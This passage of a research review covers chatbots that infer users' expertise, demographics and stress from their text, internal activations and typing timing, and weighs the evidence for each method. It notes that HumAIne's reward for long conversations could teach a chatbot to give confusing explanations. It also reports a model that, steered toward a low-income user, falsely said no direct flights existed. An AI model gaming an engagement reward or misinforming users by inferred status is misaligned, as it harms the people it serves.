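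*ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025) infers how much a user of a technical support chatbot knows about computers. It divides the subject into 23 areas, such as malware and file management, and scores the user's knowledge of each from 1 to 5. A user who asks how to decrypt ".locky files encrypted by ransomware" gets a 5 for malware, while one who writes "My PC wants money to free my locked files" gets a 2. The system uses only the conversation, not typing speed.

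Every score starts at 3. After each relevant message, the system takes a weighted average of the new score s and the stored score p:

pᵢ = αᵢ · sᵢ + (1 − αᵢ) · pᵢ₋₁, with αᵢ = 0.8 / (1 + 0.1i).

The weight α shrinks as the number of messages i grows, so early messages change the profile quickly and later ones change it less. This works when every message is about the user. Suppose a medical version gave the daughter's first question about the scan a 1 and her question about beta blockers a 5. Her score would fall from 3 to about 1.5 and then rise to about 3.8, still well short of 5. A misattributed message should be removed from the profile, but the formula can only reduce its influence.

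To test the system, David and colleagues gave 63 people a questionnaire about their technical knowledge and found three groups: novice, intermediate and advanced. They generated artificial users based on these groups and, after quality checks, kept 263 of them, with 1,315 conversations. They report that the gap between true and inferred scores shrank by up to 55 to 65% after a single message.

That figure applies only to users at either end of the scale. The error fell by 65% for novices and 55% for advanced users, but rose by 75% for intermediate ones. Across subject areas, the average reduction was about 30%. David and colleagues attribute this pattern to the more distinctive words that experts and beginners use. The starting score of 3 must also contribute, since it is already nearly right for intermediate users and almost any adjustment makes it worse. With more messages, the mean absolute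 error settled between 0.3 and 0.65 points, which the researchers consider too small to affect how a chatbot should phrase its advice.

The artificial novices may have been too easy to recognise. The instructions for creating them suggested people such as traditional craftspeople who work by hand and prefer paper, and many real beginners are nothing like that. David and colleagues also tried the system on five real people, all graduate engineering students with the same problem to solve, and saw a similar pattern of errors. One student had a true score of 2.66 for file management, and the first message moved the estimate from 3 to 2.8. A test on five engineering students cannot show how well the system recognises a beginner, and the study did not test whether adapting the answers helped anyone.

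### A picture of the user inside the model

ProfiLLM records its scores in a form that a developer can read. A language model may also hold information about the user in its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines LLaMa2Chat-13B, which represents each token at each layer as 5,120 numbers. A particular combination of these numbers might represent the user's age or gender, even if no single number does.

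A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for such a combination. It multiplies each number in the list x by a learned weight from a second list θ, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(x · θ).

Chen and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models play users with known attributes, which produced 13,900 conversations. After the user's last message, they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and recorded the model's internal activity at that point. Each probe learned to separate one group, such as children or adolescents, from everyone else. On conversations held back from training, the best probes reached 94 to 98% accuracy.

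Accuracy generally rose in the model's deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not only picking up the wording. But *How High Is 0.6?* later found that the wording alone allows about the same accuracy, so the probes' success does not show that the model uses the information. Chen and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence that it does. They trained a second set of probes on the model's activity at the end of the user's message, then added the direction each probe had found to the model's activity while it wrote. The model then processed the same question as if it came from, say, an older adult or an adolescent. GPT-4 judged which of two answers was meant for which user, and over 30 questions per attribute it was right 93 to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

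This comes close to the test that Jin and colleagues considered out of reach in the same year, in which an experimenter sets the user's background directly without changing the wording. It also showed that the effects go beyond tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report similar internal directions in several open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can inspect) and further evidence that these directions influence the answers.

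Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed the four readings beside the chat, with the system's confidence as a percentage, and let users change the readings. They tested it with 19 people, mostly students and researchers, who asked for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were 78% accurate on average, well below the results on artificial conversations. The team did not ask participants about socioeconomic status, so they could not check that reading. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

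Even when the dashboard's reading of a user was wrong, it often matched the chatbot's behaviour. One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the system had classed him as female. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got longer, more detailed answers after setting the gender to male, a difference they could not have discovered in an ordinary chat window.

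Participants wanted to see the readings (an average of 6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.0), and five volunteered that they preferred the controls to explaining themselves in a long prompt. But five found it uncomfortable to see what the system had inferred, and seven worried about privacy, some of them because advertisers might use the information. Ordinary writing can reveal the same attributes to anyone who tries to extract them. One participant pointed out that correcting a wrong guess could also be unpleasant, since someone with a low socioeconomic status might not enjoy having to select "low". They would also have to tell the chatbot something it was supposed to infer without being told.

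## What response time and typing speed can show

A chatbot can also infer things about users from how they type and how long they take to reply. Suppose two patients both reply "ok thanks" to an explanation of their heart scan. One sends it immediately, and the other first types and deletes three longer replies. Only a record of the typing could show that the second patient may have more to ask. *Keystroke dynamics* is the timing pattern of key presses and releases, and typing speed is the simplest measure of it.

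### What the software has to record

Makridis and colleagues calculate the response time for each turn i as

RTᵢ = t(reply sent) − t(chatbot's message),

and the typing speed as

TSᵢ = Cᵢ / (t(reply sent) − t(typing started)),

where C is the number of characters in the reply. A chatbot's server normally knows when each message arrived, which is enough for the first formula but not for the second. Suppose the chatbot's message appears at 14:00:00 and a reply of 40 characters arrives at 14:01:00. Dividing 40 by 60 gives 0.67 characters per second, which would be extraordinarily slow typing. If the user started typing at 14:00:52, the real speed was 5 characters per second. To find this out, the page or app has to record the first key press.

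Other signals require a more detailed record:

| Signal | Calculation | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | From the chatbot's message to the sent reply | Two message times |
| Typing speed | Characters divided by typing time | The first key press and the time of sending |
| Hold time | From pressing a key to releasing it | Every press and release |
| Interval between keys | From one key to the next | Every press, and for some versions every release |
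| Backspaces | Number of presses | Which key the user pressed |
| Pauses | Intervals above a chosen limit | Every press |

A short script in a web page can collect all of this. For *Does Peoples' Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?*, Freihaut and Göritz (2021) used one that logged the time and key code of each press and release, and they calculated 11 features from the log. Two consecutive keys give six timing features, according to *Keystroke Dynamics*, a survey by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023). If a user presses P at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 90, then presses A at 150 and releases it at 230, the hold times are 90 and 80 milliseconds. The other four features are the intervals from press to press (150), release to press (60), press to release (230) and release to release (140). Researchers use "latency" for more than one of these intervals, so results from different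 studies are not always comparable.

Typing speed is also less clear than it looks, because the formula counts only the characters that the user sends. Someone who types 100 characters, deletes 60 and sends 40 appears slower than someone who types the same 40 without deleting any, even if both press the keys equally fast. Counting backspaces would reveal the difference on a computer. *Cyberoception* (2025) counts them on smartphones as a sign of typing errors, but warns that auto-correction and predictive text may distort the count.

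### The parts of a delay

A response time has at least four parts:

RT = reading + thinking + typing + absence.

Thinking time is usually the part of interest, since a user who hesitates may be unsure or worried. Suppose the chatbot's message in the example above was 200 words long. At 240 words a minute, the user needs 50 of the 60 seconds to read it. The formula counts response time until the user sends the reply, so the remaining 10 seconds include 8 seconds of typing. The user thought for about 2 seconds, although a minute's delay might look like hesitation.

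Even this estimate depends on a guess about reading speed. Someone who reads 300 words a minute finishes in 40 seconds and has 12 left to think. At 200 words a minute, reading the full answer would take 60 seconds, longer than the 52 that passed, so the user must have skipped part of it. A fairly small error in the assumed reading speed can therefore change the estimated reading time by more than the thinking time.

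Not everyone reads chatbots' answers at a steady rate either. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 people and used webcams to track where they were looking. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer. When participants compared two answers, a model that used these records correctly predicted their choice 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models that had only the text. But Chang and colleagues logged mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second, which provides much more data than a single response time.

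Measured response time also depends on when timing starts. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made a chatbot wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word, then released the text at 25 tokens a second. At that rate, a 200-word answer of perhaps 270 tokens takes another 11 seconds to appear. A system that starts timing when the user sends the previous message would count up to half a minute of its own delay as part of the user's response time.

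Absence is the hardest part to measure, because a web page can detect that a user has switched to another tab but not that she has gone to answer the door. A single absence can also greatly raise the mean response time. If a user takes 30 seconds over each of nine replies and 20 minutes over the tenth, the mean is 147 seconds and the median is 30 seconds.

### Why clear preferences give fast choices

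The best-developed theory of what thinking time means is the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, which describes a person choosing between two options. The person gathers evidence, which fluctuates randomly but tends to move towards the option they prefer. When it reaches a boundary, they choose. If the evidence starts at 0, its value at time t is

E(t) = v·t + s·B(t).

Here v, the drift, is the strength of the preference, s is the amount of noise, and B is a continuous random walk (Brownian motion). The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches a, and the second if it reaches −a. A large a describes a cautious person who wants a lot of evidence before deciding. The model gives

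P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²)),

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²).

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When there is no preference (v = 0), the mean decision time is a²/s². With a = 2, s = 1 and time in seconds, the formulas give:

| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the first option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 s |
| 0.25 | 73% | 3.7 s |
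| 1 | 98.2% | 1.9 s |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.0 s |

The last two rows show why response time could be useful. A person with a preference of 1 and a person with a preference of 2 both choose the first option almost every time, so it is hard to tell them apart by their choices. But the person with a preference of 2 decides in about half the time.

These are averages, and single decisions vary a lot. The standard deviation is about 1.3 seconds with a preference of 1 and about 3 seconds with a preference of 0.25, so one quick choice is weak evidence of a strong preference. Caution also slows decisions, as a weak preference does. In this model, someone with caution a = 3 and preference v = 1 takes 3.0 seconds on average, and so does someone with a = 2 and v = 0.5.

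### Learning preferences from response times

Shen Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turned the theory into a practical method. They code a choice of the first option as 1 and of the second as −1. In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a. With v = 1 and a = 2, for example, the average choice is 0.96, the average time is 1.93 seconds, and the ratio is 0.5. A system can calculate this ratio for many pairs of options and use ordinary linear regression to estimate which features the person values. The method does not require a measure of the person's caution, a, because it is the same for all their choices and does not affect the ranking.

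Shen Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of people's choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, then simulated how a system would search for that person's favourite option in a limited time. With response times, the system picked the wrong option less often than with choices alone. Response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak. Because the simulated choices followed the drift-diffusion model, the test could not show how much worse the method would perform if people behaved differently. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable when people's attention varies, as it does among crowdworkers.

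Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a training method in which small errors in estimating response times do not bias the learned preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) presents a method that directly learns the ratio of expected choice to expected time. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a system given only a new person's choices cannot always adapt correctly to that person, but adding response times solves this problem if the drift-diffusion model holds. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of an anonymous group. According to the same paper, the standard datasets of human preferences for training language models do not yet record response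 times.

The results on real ratings of chatbots' answers are less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) rank each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and train a model to treat the fast ones as strong preferences. Comparing times only within one annotator removes differences in personal speed. In simulations, the method needed only 61 to 83% as much data to match an ordinary one. But they found that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language models' answers.

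The reason may be that MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which made the recorded times longer. The method worked with a better measure of strength, the agreement among four annotators, which improved the model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength improved it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, so asking people directly did not help much here either.

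Free conversation is harder to interpret than any of these choices. When a person picks between two displayed options, the alternatives are known, one click ends the decision, and the system can average over many similar choices. A chat user can write anything, and usually writes each message once. Shen Li and colleagues assume that the time a person spends on everything except deciding is constant, and report that ignoring this time made little difference. In the 60-second example, reading and typing take up 58 seconds, and that time varies with the length of each answer and reply.

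A chatbot could recreate the easier situation by showing two short answers and timing the user's choice. The chatbot would still have to ask the user a question, but the response time would add information to the answer.

### Stress and emotion in typing

Typing could also reveal a user's state more directly, because stress affects muscles, attention and motor control. In *The Influence of Emotion on Keyboard Typing*, Lee, Tsui and Hsiao (2015) played emotional sounds to people who then typed a fixed string of digits. Arousal, or how stirred up a person is, affected how long they held the keys and how long they took between keys. Whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant had no detectable effect on either timing. A chatbot relying on these features might detect that a patient is agitated after reading her test results, but not whether she is frightened or relieved.

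Freihaut and Göritz describe an experiment by Vizer and colleagues (2009) in which 24 people wrote fictitious emails. A program distinguished emails written under mental stress from neutral ones with 75% accuracy, and those written under physical stress with 62.5%. The program used features of the language, such as the number of different words, as well as keystrokes, so it may have been less accurate with keystrokes alone.

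Freihaut and Göritz ran two larger experiments and found no consistent link between stress and typing. In the laboratory, 53 people did mental arithmetic, under pressure or at ease, and then typed six-digit numbers. Only one of the 11 typing features differed, and only slightly: the average interval between keys was 589 milliseconds after the stressful version and 570 after the easy one. In an online experiment with 924 people, that result did not recur, but another feature differed significantly. A program could not detect from the typing in either experiment whether a person had been under stress, even when it took the person's usual typing into account.

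These results do not rule out an effect, because the online task made people only slightly more stressed and typing a code is unlike writing to a chatbot. But stress was also hard to detect in office workers doing their ordinary jobs. In *One does not fit all*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025) followed 36 of them for eight weeks, recording their mouse use, typing and heartbeat and asking them to report their stress. A model trained on other people's data gave estimates that correlated at only 0.078 with a person's reported stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ranking.

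Models trained on the person's own mouse and keyboard data reached a correlation of 0.188. The correlation rose to 0.296 when Naegelin and colleagues chose the best combination of algorithm and signals. If stress and the estimates both followed a bell curve, models with these three correlations would correctly classify someone's stress as above or below the median about 53%, 56% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

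*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* notes in its review of earlier research that some deep learning models predict emotion accurately from typing, although individual typing features correlate only weakly with emotions. The review *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* reports mixed findings. One study associated more severe depression with longer delays between keys, while another associated psychological distress with slightly shorter delays (a correlation of −0.07).

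Three studies in that review combined several keystroke features and scored much higher, between 0.89 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But they tested for signs of depression, whereas a chatbot that adapts its next reply needs to detect a change of mood within a few messages.

### Other reasons for a slow reply

Even if stress reliably changed how people type, a system would have to distinguish its effects from those of everything else that changes typing. *Identify user features impacting keystroke, mouse and touchscreen dynamics* (2025) lists seven important user characteristics: emotion, gender, skill with the device, command of the language, hand habits, familiarity with the software and the urgency of the task. A nurse writing in her second language on a phone may type more slowly than a frightened patient at a desk.

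A disability can affect several measures at once. A tremor may lengthen the time between keystrokes and increase the number of corrections, while someone who uses a screen reader may take longer to get through an answer. A system that treats slowness as confusion could then give these users simpler answers that they don't need and didn't ask for.

Tiredness also changes typing. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, study phone typing as a possible way to assess mental fatigue. A change in typing is harder to attribute to one state when typing can reflect several.

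Some messages involve hardly any typing. Dictation may produce whole sentences without a key press. If the patient pastes a 900-character echocardiogram report and sends it a second later, the formula gives a typing speed of 900 characters per second. Software can detect most pasting and exclude those messages, but they may be the ones where the user most needs help.

Users' expectations of a chatbot can also affect how quickly they respond. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people language models whose abilities they described accurately, overstated or understated. When inventing funny acronyms, people who expected too much of their model sent more and shorter messages, with shorter gaps between them. Those who expected too little wrote longer messages and waited longer between them. The differences were weaker on the other two tasks,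 and the acronym task always came last, so the effect may depend on the task or on time spent with the model. Still, a longer gap in this experiment could result from the description the user read beforehand.

Comparing users with their own past behaviour removes some of these differences. In *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability*, Unni, Gowda and Smeaton (2021) logged two people's everyday typing and measured the interval between the letters in the ten most common English letter pairs. The two people's average intervals were similar, at 117 and 109 milliseconds, but one averaged 476 milliseconds between R and E and the other 52. A general rule about slow typing would be wrong for at least one of them. Even with each person's own average as the baseline, changes in typing had little correlation with changes in heart rate variability, a common indicator of stress.

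### How much one slow reply should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a slow reply should change a chatbot's estimate. Suppose the system gives a 20% probability that a user is anxious. Suppose also that anxious users take more than a minute to reply in 50% of cases, and other users in 40%. After one such reply,

P(anxious | slow) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.24.

A slow reply raises the probability that the user is anxious from 20% to 24%, which hardly justifies a different answer. These percentages are invented, but they are not too pessimistic. They make a slow reply 1.25 times as likely from an anxious user as from anyone else. By the same bell-curve calculation, the ratio was roughly 1.3 for the personalised mouse and keyboard models in the office study, even though those models used many features instead of one delay.

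A user's words can be much stronger evidence than response time or typing speed. If 30% of anxious users and 2% of others would write something like "I can't stop looking it up", such a sentence alone would raise the probability that the user is anxious from 20% to 79%.

Slow replies in a row often have the same cause, such as a small keyboard or a noisy room, and then the fifth adds almost no evidence to the first. If each were independent evidence, five in a row would raise the probability to 43%.

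A better baseline would help more. If the system had a record of how quickly this user normally answers a message of that length, an unusual delay might be twice as likely when she is anxious, and one slow reply would raise the probability that she is anxious to 33%. To interpret her delays, however, the system needs examples of her behaviour labelled with how she felt at the time. Collecting these examples from a user to interpret her later signals is called *calibration*. The user usually has to supply the labels, so the system may have to ask her quite a few questions at first, even though it is meant to avoid asking them.

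## Two experiments with chatbots that read typing behaviour

Two experimental chatbots, HumAIne and ExPerT, combine typing behaviour with the user's words. HumAIne was tested only on simulated users, whereas ExPerT was tested on people and calibrated for each of them, so its results are much better evidence of what typing behaviour adds.

### From signals to prompt in HumAIne

HumAIne's interface records response time, typing speed and the length of the session. Another component analyses the user's text for sentiment, grammatical errors per word and complexity. Makridis and colleagues define complexity as

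CL = α × ASL + β × TTR,

where ASL is the average sentence length in words, TTR is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and α and β are weights.

This formula can easily rank two users in the wrong order. The nurse's question "LVEF 45, was 58 last year, follow-up interval?" has eight words, all different, and scores 8α + β. The patient's "it says 45% and I can't stop looking it up" has ten words, nine of them different, and scores 10α + 0.9β. The patient's message therefore counts as more complex unless β is more than 20 times α.

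A *profiler*, the program that turns these measurements into a user profile, learns in two stages. In the first, a language model plays invented people, each with a generated life story, and the profiler learns to infer their characteristics from the conversations. The designers assigned these characteristics, so the correct answers are known.

The second stage takes place in conversations with real users and relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward:

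R = Σ rₜ, with rₜ = f(turn lengthₜ, feedbackₜ).

Feedback here means the user's ratings and the sentiment of their messages. Makridis and colleagues also list long conversations and return visits as signals to reward. The learning method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each update can change the chatbot's behaviour, so that users do not face sudden changes.

Rewarding long conversations could train the chatbot to give confusing explanations. A patient may leave after two messages if the chatbot explains her heart scan clearly, but ask ten more questions if the explanation is confusing. The confusing explanation would then receive the higher reward, unless ratings and sentiment outweighed length.

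Finally, a component called the Prompt Manager converts the profile into instructions for the language model. It bases the difficulty of the language on the complexity score, the amount of detail on engagement and response times, and the tone on sentiment and feedback. It bases the use of specialist terms on grammar and typing speed, as stand-ins for expertise. A nurse writing in her second language could therefore get fewer of the technical terms she uses every day.

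### A test without anyone typing

To test HumAIne, Makridis and colleagues generated 50 simulated users who differed in age, occupation, expertise and patience. These users talked to HumAIne and to a version without a user profile, on ten topics such as health and personal finance. Average satisfaction was 0.173 with personalisation and 0.119 without it, a statistically significant increase of 45%.

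The designers assigned the simulated users a "response speed", along with stress and confidence, so any relation between speed and stress came from the design and not from human behaviour. The comparison also switched the whole profile on or off, so it cannot separate the effect of typing speed from that of the user's words. HumAIne uses typing speed to match the user's expertise, but the score for this rose only from 0.167 to 0.189, while the general personalisation score rose from 0.089 to 0.234.

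The satisfaction scores are hard to interpret. Makridis and colleagues planned to measure satisfaction mainly on a scale from 1 to 5, but all the scores they report lie between 0.034 and 0.318. They do not explain how they got from one scale to the other. If they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated users were very dissatisfied with both chatbots.

The reported speed of the conversations is inconsistent too. An average session had 23 messages and lasted 4.13 minutes, or 5.6 messages a minute, but the paper reports 334.55. The two figures differ by a factor of 60, so the sessions may have lasted 4.13 seconds. In that case each message took an average of 0.18 seconds, far too short a time for a person to read or type it.

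The number of sessions is also unclear. The text gives 150, three for each simulated user, while a chart caption gives 50. The reported test statistic (t = 4.394) is about what two separate groups of 50 scores would produce, although every simulated user talked to both chatbots. The test provides no evidence that response time or typing speed helps a chatbot understand real users, though these problems don't show that HumAIne's design would fail with them.

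The earlier research behind the idea is also hard to check. Makridis and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by J. Liu and others, "Adaptive chatbot personalization through implicit user signals", with using response time and typing speed to build user profiles. They cite it as appearing in *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, but it is not in dblp's contents list for that year (*IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing, Volume 14*). It is also missing from VisionBib's list for the 2024 volume (*Journals starting with affc*), which might have included a paper that appeared online in 2023.

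A search for the title finds no other mention of the paper. The nearest match in the 2023 volume is about recognising personality traits from smartphone typing. The reference may have the wrong title, journal or year, but readers cannot use it to check what the cited study did or found.

### Twelve numbers for every word

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) uses typing for the narrower purpose of estimating how much a user knows about the subject of each question. The scale has five levels: novice (1), beginner, intermediate, proficient and expert (5). The system makes a new estimate for every question because a person's knowledge varies by topic. Participants in the experiment also revised their view of their own expertise during a session, raising it as a subject became familiar and lowering it when they met something unexpected.

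The software records every key press and release and groups them by word. For each word, it takes the hold time and the four intervals between consecutive keys. The means and standard deviations of these five timings, plus the number of backspaces and the typing speed, make twelve numbers.

One participant typed "Explain the symmetry elements of molecules." They pressed backspace seven times while typing "Explain" and never while typing "molecules", and their speed rose from 168 keystrokes a minute on the first word to 687 on the last. The time between key presses in "Explain" averaged 4.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 21.5 seconds. These figures fit a single pause of about two minutes, during which the participant may have been thinking, reading the task or distracted.

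ExPerT also keeps a separate record of typing that the user deleted before starting on the final text. This record could reveal replies that a user typed and deleted before sending "ok thanks", but leaving it out in this experiment raised the mean absolute error only slightly, from 0.398 to 0.403.

The system gives the question and the typing record to a language model, GPT-4.1, together with ten labelled examples. Each example consists of another question by the same person, its typing record and the level of expertise that the person chose for it. The model's instructions amount to a simple formula:

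estimated level = usual level + adjustment.

The model takes the usual level from the examples and adjusts it, normally by at most one level, and the result must stay between 1 and 5. Asking for a definition usually lowers the estimate by one level, and asking how to apply an idea can raise it by one. Hesitation or corrections on technical terms can lower it, but fluent typing alone cannot raise it.

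Suppose a nurse's examples put her at level 4, and she asks how a leaking heart valve changes the interpretation of an ejection fraction. The estimate of her level rises to 5 because she is applying the idea to a special case. If she also stops and corrects herself several times while typing "ejection fraction", the estimate falls back to 4.

A language model then writes the answer, using the estimated level and a description of what people at that level need. Novices are supposed to get simple, concrete explanations, and experts dense, theoretical ones. When a novice asked what molecular symmetry means, the tailored answer explained molecules, then symmetry, then the two together. An expert who asked how molecules absorb and scatter light got an answer based on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. The instructions forbid any mention of the user's expertise, so that participants could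 not tell which answers were personalised.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Park and colleagues recruited 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business. Each student spent 25 minutes on a task in each of the three subjects and had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions per task. Before sending each question, participants rated their own expertise on the five-level scale. This produced 1,270 rated questions, and the researchers treated the ratings as the participants' true levels of expertise.

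The ratings were somewhat related to actual knowledge. In a nine-question quiz after the tasks, people who rated themselves as novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the subject, while those who called themselves proficient or expert scored above 7.

| How the system estimated expertise | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Text and typing, with ten labelled examples | 0.398 |
| Text alone, with ten labelled examples | 0.488 |
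| Typing alone, with ten labelled examples | 0.790 |
| Always guessing "novice" | 0.95 |
| Strongest outside baseline | 1.162 |

Always guessing "novice" is not one of the methods that Park and colleagues tested, but its error follows from their data. Participants rated themselves as novices for 651 questions, beginners for 245, intermediate for 209, proficient for 120 and expert for 45. A system that always guesses "novice" is therefore right 651 times and otherwise off by one to four levels:

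(245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270 ≈ 0.95.

Park and colleagues emphasise that ExPerT's error is 65.7% lower than that of the strongest outside baseline, In-Dialogue Learning. But In-Dialogue Learning did worse than always guessing "novice", and the comparison was uneven. In-Dialogue Learning ran on LLaMA-2-7B, a much older and smaller model than GPT-4.1, without the ten labelled examples. It also estimated one overall level from a person's conversations, while ExPerT judged each question separately.

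The text-only version of ExPerT reduces the error from 1.162 to 0.488, which is 88% of the total reduction achieved with text and typing together. Adding typing lowers the remaining error by about 18%, to 0.398, which is a useful gain. Adding typing also helped when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, some of the 18% gain could come from better use of the examples rather than from the typing data. The instructions for the combined version have the model work out the user's usual level from the examples before looking at the new question. The text-only instructions leave out this step and only have the model compare the new question with the examples.

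Park and colleagues present a case as evidence for using typing behaviour, but it illustrates this problem. An expert in computer science asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two ways of scheduling tasks on a processor. The text-only version classified this broad request as a novice's. The combined version correctly chose "expert", and its explanation mentioned both the fluent typing and an earlier, similar question that the user had labelled as expert. The earlier label probably made the difference, because the instructions do not allow fluent typing to raise the estimate.

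The result for typing alone is also weaker than it looks. Its error of 0.790 is lower than the 0.95 for always guessing "novice", but this version had ten of the user's own labels to guide it. Its mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, was 1.600, worse than the 1.37 that always guessing "beginner" would have scored.

The fine detail of the typing record contributed little. When the researchers averaged the timings over the whole question instead of each word, the error rose only from 0.398 to 0.410. When they gave the model the raw list of key timings, the error rose to 0.483, almost the same as with no typing data.

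Participants typed technical terms faster and more evenly when they rated themselves as more expert. But 31 of the 45 expert questions were about computer science, and the statistical test treated every word as a separate observation. A few computer science students who type quickly on any subject could account for part of the pattern.

ExPerT recognised common expertise levels much better than rare ones. Its F1 score was 0.86 for novices but only 0.43 for experts. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of questions at a level that the system identifies with the share of its assignments to that level that are correct. The expert score is uncertain because there were so few expert questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.57.

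### Inference that starts with questions

Accuracy was higher when the labelled examples came from the same user than when they came from other people, and it improved as Park and colleagues increased the number of examples from one to ten. In a separate typing exercise, all participants copied the same paragraph, and their timings differed significantly from person to person.

This implicit method therefore works best after explicit calibration. The chatbot has no ratings from a new user, so it can either rely on less accurate examples from strangers or ask for ten ratings. Asking before every question would have had zero error by definition, because the experiment used people's own ratings as the truth. The benefit of inference is that the chatbot can stop asking after the tenth rating.

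None of the comparison methods predicted the user's usual level from the ten examples for every new question. If one had done so and scored close to 0.398, there would be little reason to analyse the wording or typing of new questions.

Conditions in the experiment were also unusually favourable to typing data. Participants worked on a computer in the laboratory, had an average age of 23 and could not copy and paste.

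### Stated and inferred expertise compared

An accurate estimate is useful only if it leads to better answers. In the main experiment, participants saw two answers to each question, one ordinary and one tailored to their level, without knowing which was which. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the tailored ones. Park and colleagues report this rise in their summary alongside the accuracy of their inference. But the tailored answers used the level participants had stated, so the rise is evidence for explicit personalisation.

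Sixteen of the original participants took part in a follow-up test of inferred expertise. Between them, they rated three new answers to each of 522 questions they had asked earlier, in random order and without knowing how the answers differed. One answer used the level of expertise the participant had stated, one used the level ExPerT had inferred, and one used neither. A newer model, GPT-5.3, wrote all three.

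| Participant's stated level | Questions | No expertise given | Stated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |
| All | 522 | 3.586 | 4.010 | 3.975 |

Answers tailored to inferred expertise scored 0.389 points higher than untailored ones, which was 92% of the 0.424-point gain from stated expertise. Both gains were significant. At the intermediate level, stated expertise made almost no difference, while inferred expertise helped a little. That could be chance, or "intermediate" may describe people's needs poorly.

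The difference of 0.035 points between stated and inferred expertise was not statistically significant (p = 0.241). If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about 24% of such experiments. But a study with only 16 people can easily miss a small real difference, so the result does not prove that the methods are equally good.

If the average difference per person was also 0.035 points, the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.10 points. Inferred expertise could therefore be slightly better than stated expertise, or worse by up to about a quarter of the total benefit of tailoring. To show that two methods are equally good for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter. This result would narrowly meet a limit of 0.1 points but not one of 0.05.

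In the follow-up, ExPerT's estimates depended on levels that the same people had already stated for other questions, so it did not test inference without asking. Participants also judged the answers after the original tasks were over, when they no longer needed the information. The follow-up did not include a fourth answer based on text alone, so the ratings cannot show whether using typing behaviour made anyone more satisfied.

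A test of a story-writing tool comes closer to isolating the effect of behaviour. For *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) first asked 16 engineers to write short stories and report when they got stuck. They used these reports and earlier research to link patterns such as pauses and deletions to six mental activities, including generating ideas, organising them and revising. The tool uses the writer's behaviour and the text so far to estimate which activity the writer is engaged in, then chooses among 14 types of help. It offers suggestions after a short pause in typing, without being asked.

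In the first of two tests, 11 people used both this tool and ordinary written requests to an AI system. The tool seemed to help them express themselves and explore ideas, but it also raised problems with timing and control. In the second, 10 people used two versions that offered suggestions unprompted. One based its suggestions on the text alone, and the other also used the behavioural signals.

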